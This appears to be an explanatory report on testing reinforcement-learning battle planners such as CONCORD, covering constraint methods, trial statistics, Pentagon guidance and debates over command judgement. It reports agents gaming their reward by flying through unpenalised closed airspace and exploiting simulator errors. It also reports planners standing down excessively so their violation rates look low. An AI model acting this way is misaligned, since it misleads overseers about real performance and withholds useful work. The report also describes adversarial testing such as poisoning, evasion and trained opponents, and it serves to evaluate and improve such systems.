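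A military version of their proof might go as follows. A company is equally likely to arrive at a northern or a southern bridge, and the commander accepts up to a 50 per cent chance of losing the company. At either bridge it can rush across, which is always fatal, or wait, which is safe. A policy of rushing only at the northern bridge meets the limit, and so does a policy of rushing only at the southern bridge. A shield that permits both policies has to allow rushing at either bridge, so it would also permit a policy of rushing at both, which always loses the company.

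An agent can become dependent on its shield. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues trained 880 agents on simulated tasks to investigate this (*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, 2022). In a two-dimensional spacecraft docking task, one group of shield-trained agents docked successfully in 92 per cent of tests with the shield on, but only 34 per cent with it off. Agents were less likely to become dependent if they lost points whenever the shield intervened.

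Adding a shield only after training can also make an agent perform worse. *FAITH* (2026) reports that an agent earned less reward when its training did not account for how a safety filter would change its actions. Testers should therefore treat the agent and its shield as one system.

### How CONCORD plans a strike

CONCORD makes one decision per mission. It receives 304 numbers describing the aircraft, the targets, the closed airspace and the believed positions of the air defences. From these it builds a complete COA out of six choices:

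- When a separate flight attacks the air defences: before the strike aircraft set off, while they are on their way, or not at all.
- Which of 12 routes the strike aircraft take.
- Which of 12 routes the other flight takes.
- Whether the strike aircraft release their weapons over the target or from a distance.
- Whether decoys fly ahead.
- What share of the main air-defence sites may still be working if the strike aircraft are to continue past a turning point, with five possible values.

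These choices give 3 × 12 × 12 × 2 × 2 × 5 = 8,640 COAs. Of these, 2,304 amount to standing down, because they require some of the defences to be out of action but send nothing to attack them. A script carries out the COA the agent chooses.

A mission breaks a limit if fewer than 90 per cent of the crewed aircraft survive, if a surviving crewed aircraft returns with less than 15 per cent of its fuel, or if a crewed aircraft enters closed airspace. Each mission has only four or six crewed aircraft, so losing one breaks the first limit. The reward depends mainly on destroying targets and bringing aircraft back, and it has no term for closed airspace. A successful strike earns about 0.7 points and standing down about 0.34.

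### Training inside a certified set

Bagci and colleagues compared seven training methods. Ordinary PPO had no limits. PPO-Lag used the adjustable multiplier, and PPO-Lag+M added a mask on strike routes through closed airspace. CPO and FOCOPS built the cost budget into each update of the policy in other ways. ASCPO limited a cautious upper estimate of the cost instead of its average. The researchers' own method, HardNet-PPO, restricted the agent to a certified set of COAs:

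1. Five neural networks learn from the missions flown so far to predict the chance that a COA will break a limit.
2. A COA enters the certified set if it passes the airspace mask and even the highest of the five predictions is no more than 5 per cent. Standing down is always in the set.
3. A final layer gives every other COA a probability of zero, and PPO looks for the most rewarding policy within the set.
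4. The agent may try COAs outside the set only while violations make up less than 5 per cent of its missions in that scenario. One violation therefore stops this exploration for about 20 missions.
5. In the last 2,000 missions the agent stops exploring, and the program uses the results to adjust the risk threshold for each scenario.

The final layer comes from *HardNet* (Min and Azizan, 2024) and corrects a network's output so that it always obeys a stated rule. Min and Azizan point out that a penalty for breaking the rule does not guarantee this, especially for inputs far from the training data. In CONCORD, the rule is that the COA must be in the certified set. The layer always enforces this rule, but the set depends on predictions that can be wrong.

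The five scenarios use real terrain and fictional sides, with targets ranging from aircraft shelters to an air-defence battalion. The researchers trained each method for 8,000 missions and repeated this with three random seeds. They then tested every policy on 200 new versions of each scenario, with the defences and targets moved slightly. They tested the policy's most probable COA, which a planning tool would recommend, and COAs drawn at random from the policy, which the tool might offer as alternatives.

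### What the limits achieved

In the table, the deferral rate is the share of missions in which the strike aircraft did not continue past the turning point. The first three columns of figures are averages for the recommended COA. The last two show the highest violation rate in any one scenario and training run.

| Method | Reward | Deferral rate | Violation rate | Worst case, recommended COA | Worst case, sampled COAs |
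|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no limits | 0.686 | 0% | 44.2% | 100% | 99.5% |
| PPO-Lag | 0.581 | 26.7% | 0.4% | 5.0% | 31.5% |
| PPO-Lag+M | 0.570 | 20.0% | 6.8% | 76.5% | 74.0% |
| CPO | 0.497 | 54.6% | 1.7% | 17.0% | 19.5% |
| FOCOPS | 0.500 | 46.7% | 0.4% | 4.5% | 21.5% |
| ASCPO | 0.349 | 95.3% | 0.8% | 10.0% | 39.0% |
| HardNet-PPO, certified set | 0.574 | 26.3% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 3.0% |

Unconstrained PPO broke a limit in 1,325 of its 3,000 test missions. In 1,000 of those 1,325, it flew through closed airspace, which carried no scoring penalty and allowed slightly better routes. Bagci and colleagues did not test PPO with only the airspace mask, so it is unclear how much of the improvement that simple rule alone would have produced. The mask could not have prevented every violation, because the other 325 were losses of crewed aircraft.

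The averages also hid dangerous scenarios, as in the invented example. One PPO-Lag+M policy broke a limit in 3.9 per cent of its missions overall, which was within the budget, but all its violations came in one scenario, where the rate was 19.5 per cent, almost four times that budget. A CPO policy averaged 3.4 per cent but reached 17 per cent in a different scenario.

Only HardNet-PPO stayed within 5 per cent in every scenario and training run for both the recommended COA and the sampled alternatives. For the recommended COA, PPO-Lag and FOCOPS did just as well, with 12 violations each in 3,000 missions compared with 16 for HardNet-PPO. HardNet-PPO's advantage was in the sampled alternatives, where it had 19 violations, compared with 87 for FOCOPS and 174 for PPO-Lag. Staffs compare several COAs, so a tool with only one safe proposal would be of limited use to them.

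The safety constraints reduced reward only slightly when the agent found a workable plan. In the ten cases where HardNet-PPO's recommended COA did meaningful damage to the target, its reward averaged 0.690 points, compared with 0.692 for unconstrained PPO in the same cases. HardNet-PPO, PPO-Lag and PPO-Lag+M also received similar rewards overall, and three training runs are too few to rank them.

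### Safe plans that the agents did not find

Most of the lost reward came from two scenarios in which the constrained agents usually stood down, although safe and effective COAs existed. In Basin Ridge, where the target was a long-range air-defence battalion, one such COA was to fly the leftmost route at low level and release glide bombs without attacking the defences first. It broke no limits in 200 test missions. In Narrow Sea, a strike across open water, a safe COA was for one flight to use cruise missiles while the other attacked the defences.

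Unconstrained PPO found a safe and effective COA in 3 of its 6 attempts at these scenarios, and in the other 3 it broke a limit in nearly every mission. Excluding ASCPO, which did not learn, the constrained methods did so in 3 of 30 attempts. In 23 of the 30, they did not carry out the attack.

The training records for Basin Ridge show how this happened with HardNet-PPO. Unconstrained PPO reached its safe COA only after a period in which about two-thirds of its missions broke a limit. HardNet-PPO could not go through such a period because each violation temporarily stopped its exploration. In one run, it carried out the attack in only 58 of 1,200 exploratory missions, and 55 of those attacks broke a limit, so it settled on standing down. In another run under the same rules, it found the low-level route by chance and later attacked in 397 of 400 missions without a violation.

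HardNet-PPO broke limits in about 4 per cent of its training missions, the lowest rate of any method. This has little value in a simulator, where a crash wastes only computer time, and the rule that kept the rate low also made safe plans harder to find. Relaxing the rule may not be enough, since the methods without it also tended to stand down in these scenarios. Bagci and colleagues suggest directing exploration towards COAs whose risk is uncertain, or allowing more missions. Training used 8,000 missions, far fewer than the 212,000 battles of the first OpSim agent, and a CONCORD training run took at most nine hours.

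### What the limits leave out

CONCORD's limits cover aircraft losses, fuel and closed airspace, but not civilians near the target or the risk of escalation, so the certified set could include a COA that any staff would reject on those grounds. It could also include ineffective COAs. In Narrow Sea, one HardNet-PPO policy fired its missiles in all 200 test missions without breaking any limits, but destroyed nothing. The safe and effective COA differed only in sending the other flight to attack the defences.

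The risk predictions come from neural networks that are no easier to interpret than the policy. The final adjustment corrected some of their errors. In one run, 5.3 per cent of the missions used for checking broke a limit in one scenario, so the program lowered the threshold there from a predicted risk of 5 per cent to 1.3 per cent. But those missions and the tests used the same five scenarios as the training. In 72 of the 105 tests of recommended COAs, a policy gave the same COA for all 200 versions of a scenario, so it hardly reacted to where the defences were. The tests do not show what a policy would propose in a new scenario, or how accurate the risk predictions would be there.

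The low-level attack in Basin Ridge might work against real radar, or it might only exploit a weakness in how the simulator models low flying. The certified set cannot show which is true, because its risk predictions come from the same simulator.

Even an accurate 5 per cent limit may allow more violations than a commander expects, because it applies to each mission separately. If the risks were independent, 20 missions at that rate would have a 64 per cent chance of at least one violation.

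A planner can keep its violation rate low by standing down often, without being useful. ASCPO recommended COAs that broke limits in only 0.8 per cent of missions, but it deferred in 95 per cent. A rule that always stands down earned almost the same reward and never broke a limit. CONCORD's reward function gives standing down about half the points of a successful strike, although in a real operation other units might be relying on the attack. Bagci and colleagues therefore want a planner's violation rate reported together with its deferral rate and its effect on the target. They also want staff to know whether "stand down" means that no acceptable COA exists or only that the planner has not yet certified one, because more simulation can help only in the second case.

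## Testing before operational use

CONCORD achieved its low violation rates in its training simulator, on scenarios it had already trained on. A headquarters would also need to know how such a planner performs in other battles, against an enemy who has studied it, and with an exhausted staff.

Armed forces use test and evaluation to establish what a system does before they field it. Developmental testing checks the system against its specification and finds faults while they are still cheap to fix. Operational testing establishes whether ordinary users can do their work with it in realistic conditions. For a learned planner, a full programme might have eight stages:

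| Stage | Evidence that counts | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Define the task and conditions | Written limits on missions, terrain and forces, with pass marks set in advance | Whether the planner works |
| Validate the simulator | Predictions that match live results | Accuracy in conditions nobody compared |
| Held-out scenarios | Safe and useful plans in battles the developers have not seen | Performance in battles nobody thought to write |
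| Adversarial testing | New attackers rarely win, even with great effort | That no weakness remains |
| Trials with real staffs | Staffs plan better with the tool than without it, and catch its errors | The rate of rare failures |
| Limited live use | Sound proposals from real, late and incomplete reports | How the rejected plans would have turned out |
| Monitoring | Early warnings and a working way to switch back | Faults that leave no trace in the monitored data |
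| Retesting | The new version passes on fresh scenarios | How the next version will behave |

### Defining the task and its measures

"Helps the commander plan" is too vague to test. A testable task might be to propose three courses of action for a brigade river crossing within ten minutes, using reports up to half an hour old, with a violation rate of at most 5 per cent and no more refusals to attack than a human staff would make. The staff can also use this description to decide when to leave the planner switched off.

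For choosing the measures, Walsh and colleagues at RAND propose a scorecard. Its columns are the questions that decide whether a system can do its job, and its rows are three families of measures. Measures of performance describe the software, measures of effectiveness describe the mission, and measures of suitability describe how well the system fits the people and equipment around it. Their example is a tool for the daily air attack plan, which assigns aircraft to targets:

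| Family | Allocating aircraft to targets | Improving the whole fleet's results | Fitting into the existing headquarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Share of invalid assignments | Improvement in simulated outcomes | Use at different levels of command |
| Effectiveness | Share of targets destroyed | Losses compared with the enemy's | Time to complete the larger planning process |
| Suitability | Largest number of targets it can handle | Decision-makers' trust in its assessment | Staff able to fix errors |

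The scorecard prevents evaluators from treating a good result in one cell as evidence about the others. For example, TigerClaw's researchers measured points and casualties, which belong in the first two families, but measured nothing in the third.

Developers tend to measure what is easiest. Walsh and colleagues classified 241 metrics from 30 DARPA programmes. Of the performance measures, 44 per cent concerned soundness (roughly, whether the answers are valid) and only 10 per cent concerned robustness, which their expert panel had ranked first. They suggest this is because researchers usually demonstrate a system in limited conditions first and follow an academic habit of comparing accuracy. The percentages are approximate because the two people who sorted the metrics disagreed widely at first.

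Their own trial of two planning methods, neither of which uses RL, shows that which method is better can depend on the measure used. The problem had 20 aircraft, four tankers and 50 possible missions. A simple rule that schedules the most valuable missions first came within 17 per cent of the best possible plan in two seconds. An exact solver needed ten minutes to overtake it and ten hours to come within 2 per cent. The solver's plan also refuelled 7.5 missions per tanker flight, compared with 2.6 for the simple rule, although the plan's score did not count tanker use. A headquarters would prefer the solver if it had a day to plan, but the rule if its targets had just changed.

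### Validating the simulator

Most of the evidence about a battle planner must come from simulation, because nobody can fight hundreds of real battles to test it. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.102* (2024) contains the US rules for using simulators in operational tests. Validation compares the simulator with the real world, and accreditation is the official decision that the simulator is good enough for a specific intended use. The agency that runs the operational test makes that decision and must set the acceptable margin of error at the start.

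Testers use the simulator to predict a live event, run the event, compare the results, correct the simulator and repeat the process. They begin with components and work up to whole forces, using data from trials, training or combat. For a ground battle, they might compare simulated and real results first for a tank company's speed, then for its losses to anti-tank missiles on an instrumented range, and then for the course of a brigade exercise. The Department of Defense also requires a check on combinations of models, because two accurate models can give wrong results when one feeds the other.

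A simulator's accreditation covers only the conditions in which testers have compared it with real-world performance. Corbett notes, for example, that squads in AGAMOTTO's simulator move in preset formations, cannot send scouts ahead and have no drones or mortars. He also notes that he left its weather effects switched off. He suggests that a leader could still use the simulator to estimate how long a move will take. Testers could validate that use by timing real squads on the same routes, but this would not validate the simulator's casualty figures.

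Because RL agents exploit errors in simulators, testers should validate the simulator in the situations the trained agent seeks out, as well as those officers expected. For example, if the agent keeps sending aircraft in at low altitude, testers should separately check the radar model at that altitude against live data.

A simulator that closely matches exercises may still model the enemy poorly. An army can test its own tanks on a range repeatedly, but it has to model much of the enemy's equipment and behaviour from intelligence. When a friendly unit plays the enemy in an exercise, agreement with the simulator shows only how well the simulator models that unit.

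### How many trials are enough

Suppose a planner breaks a limit in a share p of its missions, and each mission is an independent trial. The chance that it completes n missions without a violation is:

P(no violations) = (1 − p)ⁿ

A planner that breaks the limit in 5 per cent of its missions has a 0.95ⁿ chance of completing n missions without a violation. This chance is 0.051 after 58 missions and 0.049 after 59, and it is lower still for a planner that breaks the limit more often. A tester who sees no violations in 59 missions can therefore say "with 95 per cent confidence" that the violation rate is at most 5 per cent. The confidence level describes how rarely a bad planner would pass the test. It does not mean that a planner that passed has a 95 per cent chance of being safe.

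For any other limit, the number of missions has to satisfy:

n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

| Highest acceptable violation rate | Missions needed, with no violations |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A handy approximation is 3 divided by the acceptable rate. Ten times the safety takes about ten times as many trials.

A test that allows no violations is hard on good planners. One with a true violation rate of 1 per cent would fail the 59-mission test 45 per cent of the time, through bad luck. A longer test can allow a few violations. Bagci and colleagues flew 200 missions per scenario and used the Clopper–Pearson method, which asks how high the true rate could be before so few violations became implausible. If k is the number of violations, the upper bound is the rate p that solves:

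Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, for i = 0, 1, …, k

The left-hand side is the chance of seeing k violations or fewer, and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n missions have a violation. If the true rate is 5 per cent, the chance of four violations or fewer in 200 missions is 2.6 per cent and the chance of five or fewer is 6.2 per cent, so a planner passes with four violations but not with five. The corresponding upper bounds on the true rate are 4.5 and 5.2 per cent.

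Five violations in 200 missions is an observed rate of 2.5 per cent, but it does not rule out a true rate above 5 per cent. According to Bagci and colleagues, it takes at least 16 violations to show with the same confidence that the true rate is above 5 per cent. Any number from five to 15 is inconclusive, and the tester needs to run more missions.

| True violation rate | Chance of passing: 59 missions, none allowed | Chance of passing: 200 missions, four allowed |
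|---|---|---|
| 1% | 55% | 95% |
| 2% | 30% | 63% |
| 3% | 17% | 28% |
| 5% | 4.9% | 2.6% |

The longer test is more likely to reject bad planners and to pass good ones. It is also quick to run in simulation. CONCORD's simulator takes three to four seconds to run a mission in which the aircraft attack, so 2,995 such missions would take under three and a half hours. If each trial were a two-week brigade exercise, 59 of them in a row would take more than two years, and 2,995 would take about 115 years.

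### What the numbers cover

The calculation assumes that the test missions are a random sample of the missions the planner will be used for. Fifty-nine crossings in dry weather therefore support a claim only about dry-weather crossings, and no formula can extend it to muddy ground.

Combining results from different scenarios can also hide a dangerous one. Suppose a tester flies 40 missions in each of five scenarios, and the planner never breaks a limit in four of them but breaks one in 10 per cent of missions in the fifth. The average rate is 2 per cent, and the planner has a 63 per cent chance of passing the 200-mission test. Bagci and colleagues therefore calculate a separate bound for each trained policy in each scenario.

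Setting a separate bound for each combination of conditions requires many missions. Four kinds of terrain, three kinds of weather, five enemy tactics, and day or night give 120 combinations. At 59 missions each, a tester would need 7,080 missions without a violation to support a 5 per cent upper bound on the violation rate in every combination. Each bound could also be wrong by chance. If the planner's true violation rate were 5 per cent in all 120 combinations, about six would still pass by luck.

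Near-copies of one battle, like the TigerClaw agent's 100 tests in StarCraft II, add little information however many of them a tester runs.

### Held-out scenarios

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational testing of AI-enabled systems and distinguishes four sets of data. Developers train on one, tune their settings on another and share a third with the testers. The fourth, the independent test set, stays hidden from the developers and does not overlap with the others. It must represent real operations, include both familiar and unfamiliar conditions, and allow for false or erroneous inputs.

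These rules do not apply to an RL planner, because the Department of Defense excludes RL and generative AI from the manual until test procedures for them mature. The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. The principle still carries over, with scenarios taking the place of data. A trusted outsider would write battle scenarios, keep them secret and run the finished planner on them once.

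How much the test battles should differ from the training battles depends on the claim being tested. CONCORD's tests use slightly altered versions of the training scenarios, so they show whether a policy tolerates small changes. Testing the claim that a policy can plan strikes in general would require new terrain, new mixtures of forces and new kinds of target. The Department of Defense suggests measuring how similar the test set is to the training set, so that readers can tell which claim the results support.

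Each held-out battle should also have at least one good solution that experienced officers have found independently, so that testers can tell when a planner was wrong to stand down.

### Testing with an opponent

The 59-mission rule does not apply to deliberate attacks, because an enemy does not pick situations at random. A planner might win 3,000 ordinary battles and still lose every time an enemy uses a particular trick. For the AI systems its manual covers, the Department of Defense requires realistic tests against data poisoning, which corrupts the training data; evasion, which deceives the finished system; and attempts to extract information from the system.

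The test team should freeze the finished AI commander and then train new opponents to beat it, as researchers did with KataGo. The team should also corrupt the reports it receives, since small alterations made the TigerClaw agents perform far worse. Human officers should play against it too, because they may think of feints that the simulator's programmers left out.

A red-team test is useful when it shows what an attacker needs to defeat the system. For example, if a new attacker won 40 per cent of battles after two days of training with full access to the network, a headquarters can better judge which enemies to fear. A report that the red team found no weakness means little unless it gives the team's time, access and computing power, and even then it does not prove that the system has none.

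### Common faults in published evaluations

A sensibly planned test can still mislead if its method is poor. *SoK* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2026) examined 66 papers, published between 2018 and 2025, that apply deep RL to cybersecurity. It identified 11 faults, and two reviewers independently checked every paper for each one. Every paper had at least two faults, and the average was 5.8.

| Fault | Clearly present | Partly present |
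|---|---|---|
| No evidence that training had settled on a stable policy | 42.4% | 28.8% |
| Training settings missing | 31.8% | 36.4% |
| No check on variation between training runs | 57.6% | 9.1% |
| Hidden information treated as visible | 30.3% | 30.3% |
| States, actions or rewards poorly specified | 6.1% | 53.0% |
| Changing conditions or opponents ignored | 34.9% | 19.7% |
| Gains that may come from the set-up instead of the learned policy | 22.7% | 27.3% |
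| No full case for using RL instead of a simpler method | 12.1% | 31.8% |
| Oversimplified environment | 18.2% | 22.7% |
| Task modelled incorrectly | 25.8% | 9.1% |
| Assumptions that would not hold in use | 15.2% | 13.6% |

The sample favours well-known work, because papers had to appear in a leading venue or attract many citations. It excludes systems with several learning agents, and nobody has made a comparable count for military command. But like military command, network defence involves hidden information and adaptive enemies, and some of the faults also appear in experiments on battle planning. For example, AGAMOTTO had one training run per setting, although results can vary widely between runs, as they did for Black and Darken's five managers. McFadden and colleagues recommend training at least five policies, and 20 or more for stronger claims.

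They also ran experiments to show how much the faults can affect performance. In a simulated computer network, an RL defender and an attacker took turns, and a perfect defence scored zero. A defender that had trained moving first averaged −17.2 points. When the attacker moved first, the same defender averaged −72.7. Only the order of moves had changed, which a researcher might easily have treated as a programming detail. A battle simulator that always lets the blue side act on fresh reports could make an agent similarly dependent on that timing.

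Changing the attacker had a comparable effect. A defender trained against an attacker that heads straight for the critical server scored −19.0 against it, but −104.1 against one that tries to take over the whole network on the way. A defender trained against both scored −40.2 against the direct attacker and −79.2 against the other. It avoided the worst result, but did worse against each attacker than a defender trained only against that attacker. It averaged −60.2 over a mixture of the two, hardly better than the −61.4 of the defender trained only against the direct attacker.

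In another experiment, agents that disguise malicious software did little better on average than a program that picked edits at random, because the available edits were already powerful. A battle-planning agent can be tested the same way, by comparing it with a program that chooses at random among the same scripted manoeuvres. If the random program wins nearly as often, the agent's success is mostly due to the people who wrote the scripts.

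### Trials with real staffs

A planning system that performs well on its own may still make a headquarters less effective. Officers may accept a bad plan because it arrived quickly, or waste time checking a good one. The Department of Defense wants operational tests of the AI systems covered by its manual to establish how well users can predict and interpret a system's actions, including when it operates outside the conditions it was built for, and whether users notice unexpected behaviour in time to prevent harm.

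In the clearest test design, testers randomly assign comparable staffs to plan the same operation with or without the tool. Officers who do not know which staffs had the tool then grade the plans, and the testers play each plan out against a thinking opponent. Measuring only planning speed would reward a staff for approving the first proposal on the screen. The testers should also plant errors in some of the tool's proposals, such as a route over a bridge that the latest report lists as destroyed. The share of these errors that the staffs catch measures how much protection human review gives.

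Such trials are necessarily small. If each of 20 staffs catches its one planted error, the same calculation as before shows only that the rate of missed errors is probably below 14 per cent. Participants also know they are being watched, and may check more carefully than they would ten days into a campaign. Corbett plans an in-person study of how AGAMOTTO affects the time and mental effort of tactical leaders, but his results so far come from simulation.

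### Learned agents in real aircraft

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme tested learned agents in simulation before they flew a real aircraft. In 2020 an agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot in simulation five times out of five. In December 2022 agents flew the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School operates at Edwards Air Force Base in California. They flew against simulated opponents, and the programme's managers reported some differences from the simulation results. In September 2023 an agent flew the X-62A in practice dogfights against a crewed F-16, starting with defensive positions and building up to head-on passes.

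Safety pilots sat in the X-62A throughout and could switch the agent off. DARPA reported in April 2024 that the pilots had not needed to do so during the dogfights, and that the team had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights.

Those changes show how quickly a team can improve a learned system when it can return to the simulator between flights. They also mean the 21 flights were not repeated trials of one agent. Even if they had been, 21 flights without a takeover would support only the claim that fewer than about 13 per cent of flights would need one. Because a pilot was ready to take control, the team could fly safely without first proving that the agent was reliable.

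In Sweden, Saab and the German company Helsing flew Helsing's Centaur agent in a Gripen E fighter three times between 28 May and 3 June 2025. Centaur manoeuvred the aircraft in simulated long-range combat and told the pilot when to fire. A safety pilot was on board, and on the third flight the opponent was a real Gripen D. Saab had designed the Gripen E to keep flight-critical software separate from tactical software, which makes it easier to add or change an agent without disturbing the flight controls. The three successful flights show that the agent can work outside a simulator, but they are too few to rule out a failure rate of 60 per cent.

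A headquarters could copy much of this approach. It could move from simulation to live trials in small steps, keep a person ready to take over, and separate the learned planner from the software that enforces hard limits. Several features of command make it harder to test than flight, however:

- Engineers can measure an aircraft's response to its controls very accurately. Nobody has a comparable model of how a tired battalion reacts to an ambush.
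- A practice dogfight lasts minutes, and pilots can reset and repeat it several times in one flight. A brigade attack takes days to prepare and never happens twice in the same way.
- A safety pilot can see a dangerous manoeuvre and stop it within seconds. A bad decision to commit the reserve may look reasonable for hours, and by then the units cannot come back.
- Pilots largely agree on who won a dogfight. Officers can disagree about whether a costly victory was worth it, or whether another plan would have done better.

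A planner for a narrow, frequent and reversible task would therefore be easier to test than one for a whole battle. Tests of a planner that routes supply convoys, for example, would come closer to the conditions of flight testing than tests of one that plans a river assault.

### Live use, monitoring and retesting

Limited live use could begin with the planner running alongside a staff that doesn't act on its proposals. The testers would learn how it handles late reports, misspelt place names and units that are not where the map shows them. They could also record where its plans differ from the staff's, but they couldn't observe how the planner's alternative would have turned out, because the staff carries out only its own plan. Later, the staff could use the planner for decisions that are easy to reverse.

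Once a system is in service, counting violations is a slow way to detect trouble. If a change in enemy tactics raised the violation rate from 2 to 10 per cent, the next ten missions would still have a 35 per cent chance of passing without a violation. Watching the inputs is quicker. Software can compare the terrain, force sizes and age of reports with those in training, and warn the staff when they start to differ. A sudden increase in how often officers reject the planner's proposals is another useful signal. The Department of Defense expects testers to support early detection of such drift, automatic alerts, and a way to return to an earlier version or a safer mode. An enemy deception that produces normal-looking reports would not trigger any of these alarms.

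Retraining produces a new policy, and the old policy's test results do not apply to it. The same training data can also produce different models on different runs, as happened with CONCORD. The Department of Defense recognises this possibility and requires test plans to specify when and how often developers retrain.

Repeated testing also weakens the statistical evidence. Suppose a developer submits ten versions, each of which breaks a limit in 5 per cent of missions. Each version has just under a 5 per cent chance of passing the 59-mission test, so there is a 39 per cent chance that at least one will pass. If the headquarters sees only the successful report, it will overestimate the strength of the evidence. Testers should therefore record every attempt and use fresh scenarios, since developers who keep seeing the results will start to tune the planner to the scenarios used.

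AGAMOTTO is an extreme case of this problem because it trains a new agent for every mission. The six hours that Corbett allows for planning are too short to put each agent through a months-long programme. Testers could instead examine the training procedure by drawing 59 missions at random from the range that squads might face, letting the system train an agent for each, and checking every resulting plan. If each mission took 229 minutes, as the baseline did, one desktop would need a little over nine days. If all 59 plans were acceptable, the testers could claim that the procedure fails in at most 5 per cent of such missions. Each new agent could then have a short automatic check in the two hours or so left before the planning deadline, which might catch a squad that never attacks.

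### Official guidance and the test offices

Official guidance has grown quickly since 2023. That year, the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, published *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems for the Department of the Air Force*. They found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing AI-enabled systems, and recommended putting a senior official in charge of testing.

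The manuals on AI systems and simulators took effect in December 2024. For earlier stages of development, the Pentagon added the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* in February 2025 and the *DTE of AS Guidebook*, on autonomous systems, in September 2025. The office behind this work acknowledges on its Department of Defense web page, *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, that the tools and methods are still emerging and that many AI components have become difficult to test comprehensively. In 2026 the Pentagon issued a separate manual on cyber testing during development (Jamison, 2026, *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual*).

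The AI manual excludes RL, so it gives no detailed rules for testing a planner trained that way. Such a planner would still come under the general instruction on operational testing, DoDI 5000.98, which the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* also dates to December 2024. But a programme manager would have to work out what counts as a held-out battle, how many training runs to test and when a retrained policy needs a new trial. The manual also excludes generative AI, so the same problem applies to COA-GPT and other language-model planners.

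Britain's Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI, in November 2024. Under it, project teams should manage and document the risks of an AI system throughout its life, including by testing it. NATO's revised AI strategy of July 2024 calls for a shared network for testing and validating AI across the alliance. Both documents deal mainly with principles and responsibilities, and would leave project teams to design most of an RL test.

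The US has meanwhile reduced the staff who would check the results. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which independently reviews major weapons programmes, to shrink from 94 people to 46 and ended its contractor support. The Pentagon says the cuts will save money, while critics warn of costly mistakes (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). By August 2026 the office had removed all its public reports from its website, and members of Congress Elizabeth Warren and Donald Norcross demanded an explanation.

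The Pentagon's AI office has been short of people too. The AI manual makes the head of this office responsible for guidance and best practice on testing AI. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports findings by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. The AI office's responsible AI division had filled three of its ten posts in February 2026, and 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI were incomplete in April. The office became the Super Intelligence Office in November, and *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that experts want it to publish more information, as it did under its old name.

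The armed services' own test agencies do much of the practical work, and the number of staff in the independent office does not measure the quality of a test. The office is valuable because it reviews the agencies' work without belonging to the service that wants the system. This review matters more for a learned planner than for a tank, because a buyer cannot tell by examining the planner whether its developer submitted ten versions and reported only one.

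## Human judgement, responsibility and official rules

A planner that has passed its tests might propose a river crossing for a brigade. Most of the force would use a ford, but one infantry company would attack a defended bridge to the north, where the simulator predicts it would lose 90 of its 120 soldiers. The plan would include no explanation for the northern attack. The brigade commander would have to approve, change or reject the plan, and would answer for the result.

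Writers on military AI disagree about whether commanders may act on advice whose reasons they cannot examine. Some hold that they may not, because law and responsibility require judgement. Others hold that a good test record is enough, since commanders already rely on tools and subordinates they cannot fully explain.

### The argument for reasons

*A Path Towards Legal Autonomy* (2024), a paper on turning legal rules into software, starts from the principle that people must justify decisions as well as make them. If nobody can explain a system's decision, assigning responsibility for its consequences becomes hard.

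Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, add that political and ethical choices can be built into a system's design, where the commander cannot see them. One such choice is how much to deduct from an RL planner's reward for losing a company. If the deduction was small, the northern attack may reflect the designer's view of what soldiers are worth, and a commander who signs the plan adopts that view without knowing it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame for a system they barely controlled.

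There is also a practical argument for giving reasons with orders. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, defend mission command, the US Army's philosophy of giving subordinates a purpose and trusting them to use their initiative. If the northern attack is meant to draw the enemy's reserve away from the ford, the company can break off once the reserve has moved, but if it is meant to capture the bridge, the company has to press on. A company commander who doesn't know the purpose can't choose sensibly. This may be the best argument for giving reasons, because it holds even if the planner is always right.

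### The argument for tested reliability

Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, argues that explanations mainly help the engineers who design a system or investigate its faults. The people who use it need to know when it will and won't work. A soldier can use an anti-tank munition responsibly without being able to explain how it picks out a tank. Wood compares advanced AI to animals in combat roles, which people work with by learning to predict their behaviour. He also warns that an explainable system may seem safer than it is, making its users less careful.

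The philosopher Alex John London pointed out in 2019 that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because experience had shown that it worked. By the same reasoning, a commander who rejects the better of two plans because it comes without reasons is accepting avoidable deaths. If the planner's crossing would result in 100 casualties in total and the staff's own plan in 130, insisting on an explanation would lead to 30 more casualties.

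Explanations can also mislead. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) examines whether explanations for ordinary users can meet a legal right to reasons, and finds that they may be unreliable and open to manipulation. The benefits of explanations are mostly untested on people, as the title of *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) indicates. The user studies of RL agents have had mixed results.

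Those who think commanders need reasons can reply that a commander can question a human subordinate, who shares the purpose of the operation and can face punishment for reckless advice. Wilcox and Metcalf say that good staff officers "own" a problem, as if its outcome would affect them personally. A subordinate's answer may be no more faithful than a machine's, since people do give false accounts of their own motives, but the commander can still check it against the map.

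Wood's argument also depends on predictability, which an RL planner may lack. In their later paper, Wood and colleagues write that deep RL can find strategies people would never consider, and that this ability, combined with the randomness in its choices, can make it unexplainable and unpredictable. The comparison with animals is limited in a similar way, because a dog handler works with the same dog for years, while retraining can replace an RL planner's policy overnight.

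### Testing both arguments on the sacrificed company

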